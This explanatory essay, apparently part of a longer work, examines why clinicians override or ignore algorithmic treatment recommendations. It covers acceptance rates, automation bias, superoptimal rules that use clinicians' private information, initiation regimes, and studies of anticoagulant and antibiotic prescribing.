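# When Doctors and Patients Do Not Follow Algorithmic Treatment Recommendations

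## Algorithmic treatment advice and the ways it goes unfollowed

Clinical decision support is software that compares a patient's records with medical knowledge, or with patterns in past cases, and shows the result to a clinician who is deciding what to do. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces the computer versions back to the 1970s, when they were seldom used outside universities. Most now run inside electronic health records and the screens clinicians use to order drugs and tests. The term covers reminders, reference pages and diagnostic aids, but the output that matters for treatment is the *recommendation*, which is a treatment, dose or plan that the software proposes for a particular patient.

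A clinician (a doctor, nurse or other health professional) usually decides whether to follow the software's recommendation, and the patient then carries out the decision or doesn't. The US Congress built on this arrangement when it exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition of the exemption is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves and need not rely primarily on it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US regulator's guidance on the exemption, describes clinicians weighing such advice alongside "other information and factors" that they know about. A clinician who declines a recommendation from exempt software is therefore using it as the law intends, whether or not the particular decision is a good one.

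### Where the advice comes from

Much algorithmic treatment advice comes from rules that people write by hand, in the form IF this, THEN that. If the record lists asthma and a doctor orders a non-selective beta-blocker (a heart drug that can tighten the airways), the software shows a warning. Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, describe the typical trigger in their field as a threshold, such as a level of kidney function below which a drug needs a smaller dose. These rules are easy to inspect, but they use only the record fields written into them.

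Other systems predict a risk and then recommend a treatment based on it. In the INSPIRE trials, which ran in American hospitals, statistical models used more than 60 items from the record to estimate the chance that a patient's infection involved drug-resistant bacteria. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) reports that if a clinician tried to order a broad, "extended-spectrum" antibiotic and the estimated risk was below 10 percent, a prompt recommended a standard one. The clinician could override the prompt for any reason. The model supplies only the probability; the 10 percent threshold for giving advice is a human judgement about how much risk of undertreatment to accept in order to spare patients the extended-spectrum drugs.

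A *treatment rule* maps what is known about a patient directly to a treatment, without a separate risk estimate. Statisticians also call it a regime, and machine-learning researchers call it a policy. Software can learn one from old records by looking for the choices that tended to precede good outcomes. *ABC’S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to reading such studies, uses the example of a 2025 study by Kalitmouttou and colleagues on when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in septic shock. The researchers used reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the sequence of actions with the highest expected long-run reward. With data on more than 14,000 patients, they projected that the odds of death would have been about a fifth lower had the model guided the timing. This projection is counterfactual because the model did not guide these patients' treatment.

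The newest source of algorithmic treatment advice is the language model, which generates written advice from the clinician's notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied one such system at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi between July and September 2024. The system ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

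### From the record to the patient

In one case from those clinics, a two-year-old came in with a cough, sneezing and a runny nose. The clinician correctly diagnosed a viral infection and entered a plan that included cetirizine, an antihistamine, at a dose unsuitable for the child's age. The software could access only the symptoms, findings and plan in the child's record.

The advice appeared only if the clinician pressed a button marked "AI Consult". Clinicians consulted the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 visits, or 46.8 percent. The remaining visits were cases of *non-use*, in which the clinician never opens, reads or consults the recommendation. Closing an automatic alert without reading it is also non-use.

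In this case the clinician pressed the button, the model replied, and the notes ended up with a dose that fitted the child's age. The clinician could instead have seen the advice and chosen something else, which is an *override*. *Theoretical Issues for Global Cumulative Treatment Analysis (GCTA)* (Shrager, 2013), an early discussion of the problem, separates overrides by how far they stray from the advice: picking a lower-ranked option from the software's list, picking a known treatment that is not on the list, and doing something about which the algorithm has no data. In a *modification*, the clinician takes only part of the advice.

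Physicians may change a prescription after an alert and later return to the original order. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined medication alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. The computer log recorded that physicians had dropped or changed the order after 182 of the sampled alerts. The patients' records showed that in at least 155 of these cases, the physician had placed the same order again within 48 hours.

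Last, the parent of the two-year-old has to get the syrup, measure it and give it. Parents may skip doses or stop once the child seems better, and the record would still show an accepted recommendation and a correct prescription.

The usual summary measure is the *acceptance rate*, the share of displayed recommendations that clinicians carry out. It excludes advice that nobody opened, so a tool that most clinicians ignore can still have a high rate. It also counts cases in which the recommendation matched the *clinician's inclination*, the treatment the clinician would have chosen without the algorithm (statisticians call this the natural treatment value). Advice can also have an effect without being accepted. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with physicians, seven of the 158 participants who left written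 comments said the advice had made them think harder about the case or re-evaluate it.

### Sound and unsound advice

Call a recommendation sound if carrying it out would serve this particular patient, and unsound if it would not. Clinicians may follow either kind or decline it, which gives four combinations. Park and colleagues had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse sort 382 alerts in roughly this way:

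| | Physician followed the alert | Physician overrode the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert suited the patient | 13 | 15 |
| Alert did not suit the patient | 8 | 340 |

The reviewers could not decide on the remaining six. The researchers chose 20 alerts that physicians often overrode, so these proportions do not describe alerts in general. The reviewers also agreed only modestly on whether a physician had responded well.

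The eight cases at the bottom left are examples of *automation bias*, which means accepting automated advice that one should have rejected. FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. Errors of omission are not in the table because there was no advice to follow or decline. FDA expects automation bias to worsen in emergencies, when there is little time to consider anything else. The cases at the top right are examples of *under-reliance*, which means giving sound advice less weight than its accuracy warrants.

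Clinicians in Kenya made both errors. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Clinicians followed this advice wholly or partly in 67 cases, one of which ended in an inappropriate antibiotic prescription. They did not follow it in the other 48. In one of these, the clinician overrode an unsafe suggestion, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. In 362 consultations, clinicians went ahead with a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model. By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on 58 percent of the harmful advice and 22 percent of the beneficial advice.

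That contrast looks damning, but I would not lean on it heavily.

The researchers later audited the cases they had flagged as major safety concerns and found that most were omissions, such as when the model endorsed a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who followed that advice was only keeping to the original plan, whereas following beneficial advice usually meant changing it.

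### The same acceptance rate, opposite effects

A hypothetical example shows why it matters which recommendations clinicians decline. Two hospitals each install a system that advises on 100 patients. Every patient needs one of two treatments, and the system always recommends the one the clinician was not inclined to choose. At each hospital, 50 of the recommendations are sound, and clinicians accept 50 of the 100.

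| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice, followed | 40 | 10 |
| Sound advice, declined | 10 | 40 |
| Unsound advice, followed | 10 | 40 |
| Unsound advice, declined | 40 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% |
| Patients on the right treatment without the software | 50 | 50 |
| Patients on the right treatment with the software | 80 | 20 |

The two systems are equally accurate and accepted, but on balance one results in 30 fewer patients getting the wrong treatment and the other in 30 more. Shrager suggested that monitoring whether physicians and patients accept an algorithm's guidance might be a less noisy check on the algorithm than monitoring patients' outcomes. Hospitals A and B would look identical on that check.

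The example also illustrates two quantities that trials report. The *intention-to-treat effect* is the average effect of being assigned to receive recommendations, whether or not anyone follows them. At hospital A it is a gain of 30 percentage points in the share of patients on the right treatment. The *complier effect* is the average effect of treatment among patients whose treatment changes because of the recommendation. Fifty patients at hospital A changed treatment, 40 for the better and 10 for the worse, so the complier effect is a gain of 60 points. At hospital B the two effects are losses of 30 and 60 points.

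### What the clinician may know

Clinicians at hospital A might be doing so well because they have *private information*, meaning facts relevant to the treatment choice that the clinician or patient has and the algorithm lacks.

- Appearance and behaviour at the bedside. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point to the visual and auditory cues that doctors pick up and datasets omit. Because of such cues, they argue, a doctor can outdo even the best rule from a large and perfectly executed trial.
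- History that is missing from the record, or that sits where the software does not look. Sutton and colleagues describe a system that reminded doctors to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleen. It relied on each patient's problem list, and 71 percent of the patients whose records mentioned the operation did not have it on that list.
- The patient's wishes, such as how much discomfort a longer life is worth. Some software does ask about preferences, so what counts as private depends on the system.
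- Local supply and conditions. The Kenyan model sometimes proposed tests that the clinics could not perform or drugs outside the local formulary. It also flagged a blood oxygen reading of 95 percent as abnormal, although Nairobi lies about 1,800 metres above sea level, where air is thinner.
- Facts that emerged after the last update to the record. Physicians who answered Sittig, Krall and colleagues (2006), in *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support*, complained of interaction warnings that arose from outdated medication lists.

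A doctor can know a relevant fact and still use it badly. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient looks frail and give that observation far too much weight.

It is hard to tell from medical records whether patients fare better when clinicians follow the advice, because the records can omit the reasons for an override. Suppose doctors tend to override a recommendation for mild treatment when a patient looks grey and clammy, but don't record the patient's appearance. Such patients die more often whatever the doctor does, so overrides will be associated with deaths in the records even if every override helped. This is *confounding*, the distortion that arises when something unrecorded affects both the treatment chosen and the outcome. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) advises teams that find an important confounder missing from their data, with no good proxy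 for it, to obtain it or pursue a completely different analysis. This advice is hard to follow here because the missing information is often what justified the override.

Experts who reviewed individual records have disagreed about whether clinicians were right to reject the advice. Sittig and colleagues list good reasons for an override: the benefit outweighs the risk, no good alternative exists, or the patient has already tolerated the drug. Yet in the earlier studies they cite, where clinicians overrode or ignored more than half of the advice, reviewers judged almost all of the alerts correct. In Seoul, where physicians rejected advice about as often, reviewers sided with the physicians in 340 of 382 cases. Some reasons for ignoring an alert are unrelated to the patient. In Sittig's survey, 80 percent of the doctors said they were less likely to accept alerts when running late. If clinicians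 mostly reject advice because they know something the software doesn't, software that overruled them would discard that knowledge, but if they are mostly mistaken, letting them decline advice harms patients. Which is more common, and for which clinicians, patients and kinds of advice?

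## Theory: when a clinician's extra information justifies an override

Theory cannot show whether helpful or harmful overrides are more common, but it can show how good a clinician's private information must be for an override to help. As Laurendeau and colleagues argue, doctors can outperform even the best rule from a large, perfect trial, because randomisation makes the comparison between treatments fair but adds no information to patients' records. The trial shows which treatment works better on average among patients with the same record, and a clinician can sometimes see differences between those patients that the record leaves out.

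### The frailty example

Suppose half of the patients with a disease are frail, and the record does not show which half. Treatment A works in 80 percent of robust patients and 30 percent of frail ones. Treatment B works in 50 percent of both. A perfect trial would find that A works in 55 percent of patients overall and B in 50 percent, so the best rule that uses only the record is to give A to everyone.

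A clinician who always recognised frailty would give A to robust patients and B to frail ones, and would succeed 65 percent of the time. Real clinicians make mistakes, so let q be the probability that the clinician judges a patient's frailty correctly, and assume it is the same for robust and frail patients. A robust patient then gets A with probability q and B otherwise, so treatment works in 80q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 30q percent of robust patients. For frail patients, it works in 50q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 20q percent. Half the patients are robust and half are frail, so the clinician succeeds in (40 + 25q) percent overall, which is more than 55 percent only if q exceeds 0.6.

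A clinician who is right about frailty 55 percent of the time therefore has real private information but still harms patients, on average, by acting on it. The threshold is above one half because moving a robust patient from A to B lowers the chance of success by 30 points, while moving a frail patient raises it by only 20. If a suspicion of frailty is correct with probability q, overriding helps on average only when 20q is greater than 30(1 − q), so q must again exceed 0.6.

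The assumption of equal accuracy matters here. A clinician might notice frailty only when it is obvious, say in patients who cannot get out of a chair unaided, and give A to everybody else. If this clinician identifies one in five frail patients and mistakes no robust patients for frail, he or she classifies 60 percent of patients correctly, which would only break even under that assumption. But treatment succeeds in 57 percent of patients, because a tenth of all patients switch to B and each of them gains 20 points. The benefit depends on how often clinicians are right when they override, so someone who overrides rarely can do well with modest overall skill.

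### Using the clinician's inclination as information

So far, either the clinician or the algorithm has decided alone. Alternatively, the clinician can first say which treatment they lean towards, and the algorithm can then use that as one more fact about the patient. Frailty is still missing from the record, but a clinician's leaning towards B is some evidence that the patient is frail.

Among patients for whom the clinician leans towards A, a share q are robust. A would work in 80q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 50q percent of them and B in 50 percent, so A is the better choice if q is above 0.4. Among patients for whom the clinician leans towards B, only a share 1 − q are robust. A would work in 80(1 − q) + 30q = 80 − 50q percent of these, so B is the better choice if q is above 0.6. Putting the two groups together gives the rule:

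- If q is above 0.6, each group does best on the treatment the clinician favours, so the algorithm should follow the clinician.
- If q is between 0.4 and 0.6, both groups do best on A, so it should ignore the clinician.
- If q is below 0.4, each group does best on the treatment the clinician did not favour, so it should reverse the clinician's choice.

A clinician who is wrong about frailty four times in five provides as much information as one who is right four times in five, because their judgments can be reversed. Reversing the judgments of a clinician with accuracy q is the same as following a clinician with accuracy 1 − q, so it succeeds in 40 + 25(1 − q) = 65 − 25q percent of patients.

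The combined rule therefore achieves the largest of 40 + 25q, 55 and 65 − 25q. Since the clinician alone achieves 40 + 25q and the algorithm alone achieves 55, the combination is never worse than either.

| Clinician's accuracy (q) | Everyone gets A | Everyone gets B | Clinician decides | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55% | 50% | 60% | 60% (follow) |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% | 52.5% | 55% (ignore) |
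| 0.2 | 55% | 50% | 45% | 60% (reverse) |

In the first two rows, the combination only matches the better of the two. It does better than both when clinicians judge some patients well and others poorly, and the record shows which are which. Suppose a clinician has known half of the patients for years and judges their frailty with accuracy 0.9, but is meeting the other half for the first time and judges them no better than chance. The clinician alone succeeds with 62.5 percent of the familiar patients and 52.5 percent of the new ones, or 57.5 percent overall. Giving everyone A succeeds in 55 percent. A rule that follows the clinician for familiar patients and gives A to new ones succeeds in 58.75 percent, and it never treats a clinician's choice as a reason to do the opposite.

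### Superoptimal rules

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024) proved the general result in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*. Suppose L is the patient's record, N is the clinician's inclination, and Y(t) is the outcome the patient would have on treatment t, with higher values better. The ordinary optimal rule picks the treatment with the highest E[Y(t) | L], the average outcome under t among patients with the same record. A *superoptimal* rule picks the treatment with the highest E[Y(t) | L, N], the average outcome under t among patients with the same record and the same clinician inclination.

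The superoptimal rule is at least as good as the ordinary one because it can choose separately for patients whose clinicians lean towards A and those whose clinicians lean towards B, and it can still choose the same treatment for both groups. It is also at least as good as always following the clinician's inclination, because that is itself a rule based on L and N, and the superoptimal rule is the best rule of that kind. If clinicians have no useful private information, N adds nothing and the superoptimal rule is identical to the ordinary one.

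Analysts often learn a treatment rule from hospital records by assuming that the records contain everything that affected both treatment and outcome. A clinician who claims to have useful information missing from the records is disputing that assumption as well as the rule. If doctors acted on such information in the past, it affected both treatment and outcome, so the records are confounded.

Estimating a superoptimal rule requires knowing how patients would have done on the treatment their clinician did not favour, which nobody observes in ordinary practice. With two treatments, this can be calculated by subtraction. Suppose q = 0.8. A trial shows that A works in 55 percent of all patients. Hospital records show that clinicians choose A for half of their patients and that it works in 70 percent of those. For the overall rate to be 55 percent, A would have to work in (55 − 0.5 × 70) / 0.5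 = 40 percent of the other half. B works in 50 percent of that half, so the clinicians are right to prefer it for them, and showing this does not require measuring frailty.

A more direct method is a three-arm trial that randomises patients to A, to B, or to whatever their doctor prefers. The all-A arm differs from the doctor's-choice arm only in how it treats patients whose doctors prefer B, so if the all-A arm does better, those patients should get A. In the middle row of the table, giving everyone A does better than following the doctors' choices (55 against 52.5), so patients whose doctors prefer B should switch to A. Giving everyone B does worse than following the doctors' choices (50 against 52.5), so patients whose doctors prefer A should stay on A. Stensrud and colleagues say a conventional two-arm trial cannot guarantee a rule that beats doctors' own choices, because it has no arm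 that follows those choices.

The result depends on several assumptions. A treatment must have the same effect whether a clinician chose it or a rule assigned it (consistency). For every kind of patient in the record, clinicians must choose each treatment at least some of the time (positivity). Researchers also need a sound way to estimate each treatment's average outcome for each kind of patient. If they combine a trial with hospital records, the two sets of patients must come from the same population. With three or more treatments, the subtraction leaves more unknowns than equations, so researchers have to ask clinicians which treatment they favour before randomising patients.

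Sometimes an inclination supports advice that the data alone could not justify. The 2024 study reanalyses an experiment in northern Sumatra, where researchers offered vitamin A for preschool children in a randomly chosen subset of 450 villages. The data could not show whether giving it to every child would help, because the effect on one-year survival could have been anything from a loss of 19.5 percentage points to a gain of 0.5. But among children who would take the supplement when offered, the estimated effect was a gain of 0.3 points.

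The study's main medical application is much less certain. It uses resampled data on 13,011 deteriorating patients whom doctors at 48 UK hospitals assessed for intensive care in 2010 and 2011. The doctors had to decide whom to admit within four hours. Admission was not randomised, so the researchers used bed occupancy as an *instrument*, something that changes which treatment patients get but affects their survival in no other way. (One could doubt this, since a full unit may also give worse care.) Under the doctors' own decisions, 86 percent of patients survived for seven days. The estimated survival rate was 93 percent (95 percent confidence interval 40 to 100) for the best rule based on age, sex and an organ-failure score, and 97 percent (77 to 100) for a rule that also used the doctor's inclination. Both intervals include 86 percent, so the data do not establish that either rule would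 outperform the doctors.

### When clinicians respond to the rule

Stensrud and colleagues also recast the superoptimal rule as an instruction to the clinician, with software displaying one of three messages for each kind of patient: follow the algorithm, follow your own inclination, or do the opposite of what you intended. They suggest treating the third message as a warning that something is badly wrong with current practice. Their example is Ignaz Semmelweis, the 19th-century physician who found that women died more often of puerperal fever in prestigious teaching wards, where doctors came to them from autopsies with unwashed hands. Handwashing was a much better lasting remedy than a standing order to send women elsewhere.

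A remedy of that kind also makes the old rule obsolete. Suppose researchers learn a rule while clinicians judge frailty with accuracy 0.2, so that reversing their choices succeeds in 60 percent of patients. The clinicians hear about it, retrain and reach 0.8. If the software keeps reversing their choices, success falls to 65 − 25 × 0.8 = 45 percent, worse than the clinicians alone or the algorithm alone. A clinician who expects a reversal can also state the opposite of what they want. The guarantee holds only while clinicians' inclinations carry the same information as when researchers learned the rule. The ordinary optimal rule avoids this problem because it does not depend on what clinicians think.

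Clinicians could use the same method without disclosing anything. The software would show its recommendation for each possible inclination, such as "A if you were inclined to A, and also A if you were inclined to B", and the clinician would decide. But if clinicians can override the superoptimal rule, its guarantee no longer holds either. The advice already reflects their private information to the extent that their inclination conveys it, so an override may count the same information twice. To find out whether such overrides help, researchers would have to record what clinicians intend before and after they see the advice.

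If a superoptimal rule beats the ordinary one, that is evidence that the record lacks useful information, and it may be better to measure that information. In the frailty example, a clinician with accuracy 0.8 brings the combined rule to 60 percent, but a reliable frailty score in the record would bring the algorithm alone to 65 percent.

### Autonomy against optimality

Computer scientists reached similar results by asking whether people are still needed once a machine has finished learning. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes an imaginary physician who sees the same patients repeatedly and decides each time whether to give a drug. The physician knows each patient's hormone level, mood and economic circumstances. The algorithm has a complete model of how the disease behaves but, for privacy reasons, receives only the hormone level.

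In this invented clinic, the hidden facts matter so much that the hormone level alone gives no reason to prefer the drug to no drug. At a low hormone level, 55 percent of patients are healthy after either choice, so the algorithm can do no better than choosing at random. Only 25 percent are healthy when the physician chooses, because the physician responds to the hidden facts in exactly the wrong way. If an algorithm receives the physician's intended choice and does the opposite, 85 percent are healthy. Advice that is worse than chance can therefore still be valuable, but the example is not evidence about real physicians, who are unlikely to be wrong so consistently.

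Zhang and Bareinboim prove that an algorithm that takes the human's intended action into account is never worse than one that doesn't. They also prove that ignoring human input loses nothing if human decisions depend only on things the algorithm observes. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, include both results in a wider theory that combines reinforcement learning with explicit causal models that include unobserved causes. They call a system *autonomous* if it discards the human's intention and *semi-autonomous* if it uses it. The results imply a trade-off between autonomy and optimality. When humans act on useful information that the system cannot observe, an autonomous system loses some of the achievable benefit, and more data of the same kind will not recover it.

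Doctors' time costs money, so a hospital might want the benefit of their advice without consulting them at every visit. Zhang and Bareinboim let their algorithm choose when to ask, subject to a budget, and measured total long-run reward in simulation. The total was 12,162 with no advice and 19,650 with advice at every visit. A budget of 10 percent of the running time gave 13,023, about 11 percent of the possible gain. A budget of 50 percent gave 15,580, about 46 percent of the gain, and one of 90 percent gave 18,736.

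Those returns are close to proportional because advice in this clinic is worth the same 30 percentage points at either hormone level, so asking is no more useful at one level than at the other. The trade-off may be milder in real cases. With the familiar and new patients described earlier, asking only about the familiar half captures the entire gain. The severity of the trade-off depends on whether the record can show in advance which patients the clinician understands better.

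Wang, Shi and Qi (2026), in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, extend the idea to longer sequences of decisions and to more than two treatments, and call this *super reinforcement learning*. In one of their examples, the patient has the private information. Some people with Parkinson's disease have an implanted brain stimulator that they can turn on and off according to how they feel. The device can record the brain's electrical activity but not that feeling, so the patient's choice of setting is a useful input to a recommendation.

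They also give a toy problem in which the human responds only to a hidden fact and the standard algorithm only to a recorded one. The human's average reward is 0.6, the algorithm's is 0.4, and a rule that uses both the record and the human's choice gets 1.0. To learn such rules from past data without a trial, Wang and colleagues use proxies, recorded variables that partly reflect the hidden fact. For example, patients' ratings of their own anxiety might stand in for an unrecorded mental state. The method fails if the proxies are poor, and the data alone cannot fully confirm that they are good.

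They are right that, with two treatments, a combined rule beats both the human and the standard algorithm if reversing the human's choice is best for some patients, but wrong that such patients are necessary. The rule for familiar and new patients beats both without reversing any clinician's choice, because it follows the clinician in one group and ignores the clinician in the other. This matters for applying the theory because hospitals would find it far easier to tell doctors when their judgement adds nothing than to order them to do the opposite of what they think.

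### Initiation regimes

All of these schemes need the clinician to keep supplying an inclination, but Laurendeau and colleagues object that a clinician who cannot act on an inclination has little reason to state it, or even to form one. Working out what one would do for a patient takes effort, which is wasted if software decides anyway. Clinicians whom the software has contradicted many times may answer carelessly. The problem grows when treatment involves a series of decisions, because the software would need an honest answer at every step. The researchers note that no trial has yet recorded preferences in this way throughout a sequence of treatments.

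Their solution is the *initiation regime*, in which the clinician treats the patient as usual until switching to the algorithm is expected to give a better result, and the algorithm decides from then on. The timing of the switch can differ from patient to patient. Before the switch, the clinician's inclination is visible in the treatment they give, so no one has to ask for it. At the switch, the rule can use the choice the clinician was about to make. Afterwards, it uses the growing record and the clinician's earlier choices, without asking the clinician again.

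The best initiation regime does at least as well, on average, as clinicians alone or the ordinary optimal rule alone, because the options include never switching and handing over at the first decision. In theory, a superoptimal rule that kept consulting the clinician could do better still, but it would depend on what clinicians would have wanted for patients whose care they no longer control, which is much harder to learn.

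The approach suits illnesses in which the clinician's advantage fades. Early in treatment, a doctor may notice frailty, subtle symptoms or the first signs of toxicity before anyone records them. Later, the record contains more test results and responses to treatment. Laurendeau and colleagues cite a 1998 trial of computerised dosing for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, as a rough precedent. Physicians chose the doses for 79 percent of patients in the computer arm during the first three weeks, until the computer had enough history for clinicians to trust it. That arm kept patients' clotting closer to target than standard care did. However, the trial did not compare different times for switching from physician to computer dosing, so its results cannot establish that early physician control helped.

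Their case study concerns chronic lower back pain. A real trial randomised 630 patients first to the drug duloxetine or enhanced self-care, and three months later to exercise with manual therapy or a form of psychological therapy. Because the trial did not record what physicians would have recommended, the researchers used synthetic data, with 630 simulated trial patients and 1,000 simulated patients whose physicians chose freely. They tested the resulting rules on another 20,000 simulated patients. Higher scores mean less pain and less interference with daily life.

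| | Physicians decide | Algorithm decides | Initiation regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulation | 9.80 | 9.88 | 10.10 |
| Modified simulation | 8.64 | 10.55 | 11.23 |

In the modified version, the researchers changed only how strongly the hidden factor altered the treatments' effects. Several of the averages exceed 10, the top of the pain scale, so the differences do not translate directly into points of pain relief. The simulation confirms that the method can find a better rule when one exists. Because its patients are invented, it cannot establish whether physicians who treat real back pain have this kind of private information.

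To learn an initiation regime, researchers also need a trial that randomises some patients at the first decision and leaves others in ordinary care until a later one. Combining a standard sequential trial with separate records of ordinary care is not enough, because neither includes patients who switch to assigned treatment after a period under their own physician. In the simplest case, with two treatments at each of two decision points, the required trial has seven arms instead of the standard four.

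Under an initiation regime, once the decision has passed to the algorithm, it cannot return to the doctor. This is a drawback when the doctor's private information grows with time, as when she learns after six months that a patient has been skipping tablets or can no longer manage the stairs.

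## Prescribing records: do clinicians who depart from advice know better?

Prescribing records contain many cases in which a doctor departed from what a guideline or algorithm would have advised. If those doctors were acting on good information that the guideline or algorithm lacked, their patients should have done better than they would have on the recommended treatment. Researchers cannot check this directly, because a record contains the patient's outcome only under the treatment the doctor chose. When a doctor withholds a blood thinner and the patient has a stroke, the record cannot show whether the drug would have prevented it.

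Comparing treated patients with untreated ones does not solve the problem, because of confounding. In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022) made this comparison using US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) records of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Even after adjusting for many recorded characteristics, they found slightly more strokes among patients whose doctors had prescribed blood thinners, although randomised trials had shown that these drugs cut strokes by about two thirds. They concluded that doctors had tended to treat the patients who were most likely to have a stroke.

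They therefore took treatment effects from randomised trials instead and asked whether doctors had given the drug to the patients who stood to benefit most.

### Blood thinners for atrial fibrillation

About 5 percent of untreated patients with atrial fibrillation have a stroke each year. Anticoagulants (blood thinners) prevent many of these strokes but more than double the risk of major bleeding, so doctors have to choose whom to treat. In 2006 the American College of Cardiology recommended basing the choice on the CHADS2 score. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. Under the guidelines of the time, patients with two or more points were supposed to get an anticoagulant, while aspirin could be enough for those with zero or one.

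This advice was a published guideline based on a score that doctors can add up in their heads, so it was much simpler than a learned treatment rule. Some doctors who departed from it may never have worked out the patient's score, which is closer to not using the advice than to overriding it.

Abaluck and colleagues searched clinical notes for the string "chads" to find out which doctors used the score, and counted a doctor as aware of the guideline from the first mention onwards. Their data covered nearly 5,800 doctors and 113,000 newly diagnosed patients between 2002 and 2013. By the end of that period, almost 70 percent of the doctors had mentioned the score. Before their first mention, doctors treated about half of their patients, more or less regardless of score. Afterwards, the share they treated fell by 4.7 percentage points among patients who scored zero or one and rose by 1.7 percentage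 points among the others, though the increase could be due to chance. Doctors who knew about the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40 percent of cases.

The researchers then estimated how much each patient stood to gain from anticoagulants. They pooled individual data from eight trials and used machine learning to predict the drug's effect from characteristics such as age, blood pressure and past illnesses. To check the predictions, they fitted the model to seven trials and tested it on the eighth. The predicted differences between patients were real but about twice as large as they should have been, so the researchers shrank them. After this correction, the model predicted that the drug would lower the one-year risk of stroke by about 3 percentage points for patients near the bottom of the range and 6 points for those near the top. The CHADS2 score accounted for about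 half of this variation.

By these estimates, treating all the VHA patients would prevent 409 strokes and cause 187 major bleeds per 10,000 patients per year. Doctors treated 49.8 percent of patients and prevented 49.4 percent of the preventable strokes, about what they would have achieved by choosing patients at random. The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing whom to treat, with about the same number of prescriptions.

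| Who gets the anticoagulant | Share of preventable strokes prevented |
|---|---|
| The patients doctors actually chose | 49.4% |
| The patients doctors would choose if all were aware of the score | 50.6% |
| Patients with the highest CHADS2 scores | 56.3% |
| Patients with the largest estimated benefit | 60.3% |

The last row shows 22 percent more strokes prevented than under the doctors' actual choices, or about 45 more per 10,000 patients each year, with no extra bleeding. In the working-paper version, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) put the gain from stricter adherence at 24 percent, and an earlier draft by Abaluck and colleagues put it at 47 percent. Every version shows a gain from adherence, but the estimate roughly halved between drafts, so its size depends heavily on modelling choices. Achieving the 22 percent gain would also require doctors to follow a new guideline built from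 the trial data. Strict adherence to the score they already had would prevent 14 percent more strokes.

### What "measurable" leaves out

Abaluck and colleagues conclude that measurable differences in benefit do not justify most departures from the guideline. "Measurable" here means predictable from the data recorded in the eight trials, which omit much of what a doctor might notice or a patient might say.

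Doctors with excellent private information could also look as though they were choosing at random. In the frailty example, a doctor who recognised frailty perfectly would seem to be tossing a coin between treatments A and B, because nothing in the record is related to frailty. The researchers acknowledge that if doctors do have private information about who benefits, the simulations understate how well current practice works. Their own comparison of treated and untreated patients hints that some doctors do. If doctors were picking out patients at high risk of stroke in ways that the adjustment missed, they knew something about stroke risk that the adjustment did not capture, and high-risk patients tend to gain most from the drug. (Records are also unreliable about when strokes happened, which could distort the comparison.)

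Bleeding is a larger gap in the analysis. The researchers found no reliable way to predict which patients an anticoagulant would harm, so they assumed that it adds 1.8 percentage points to every patient's risk of bleeding. But doctors commonly say they withhold anticoagulants from frail patients because they fear bleeding. The simulations therefore leave out the difference in risk that these doctors believe they are acting on. Investigators in three of the eight trials also set aside patients they considered ineligible for anticoagulants before randomising the rest.

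The researchers tried to close these gaps by adding signs of frailty and fall risk from the VHA records, such as dizziness, old fractures and Parkinson's disease, as well as liver disease, alcohol abuse and earlier bleeds. These factors explained little of the doctors' choices. In another simulation, the researchers reassigned treatment only among patients with a similar predicted risk of death, and the best rule still prevented 19 percent more strokes than the doctors did.

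Doctors may also overestimate the danger. In a 2003 survey that Abaluck and colleagues cite, doctors overestimated how often warfarin, then the standard anticoagulant, causes bleeding in the brain by a factor of more than ten. Their fears are probably still sincere, since doctors depart from guidelines even when they are the patients.

Abaluck and colleagues make a strong case that doctors weigh recorded risk factors badly. Their case that departing from advice harms patients overall is weaker, because it depends on how much doctors know about their patients that isn't in the records.

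### Antibiotics before the test result

Danish family doctors offer a cleaner test of private information in one common case, suspected urinary tract infections, because the correct diagnosis becomes known whether or not they prescribe. The doctor sends a urine sample to a hospital laboratory, which reports whether it contained bacteria. The result takes three days on average, so the doctor has to choose between prescribing an antibiotic now and waiting.

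Ribers and Ullrich's *Machine learning and physician prescribing* analysed 65,919 first consultations of this kind from 2010 to 2012. Laboratories found bacteria in 38 percent of the samples, and doctors prescribed antibiotics in 39 percent of the consultations. Despite the similar rates, doctors made many errors. They prescribed for only 61 percent of the patients with a bacterial infection, and for 26 percent of those without one.

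Ribers and Ullrich trained a machine-learning model to predict infection from Denmark's national registers, which include each patient's age, past prescriptions, earlier test results, education and income. Given one infected and one uninfected patient, the model assigns the higher risk to the infected one 72 percent of the time. They compared patients with the same predicted risk and found that those who had received an antibiotic were more likely to prove infected than those who had not, so the doctors knew something that the model's predictions did not capture. The difference was greatest in the middle of the risk range, where the predictions were least certain.

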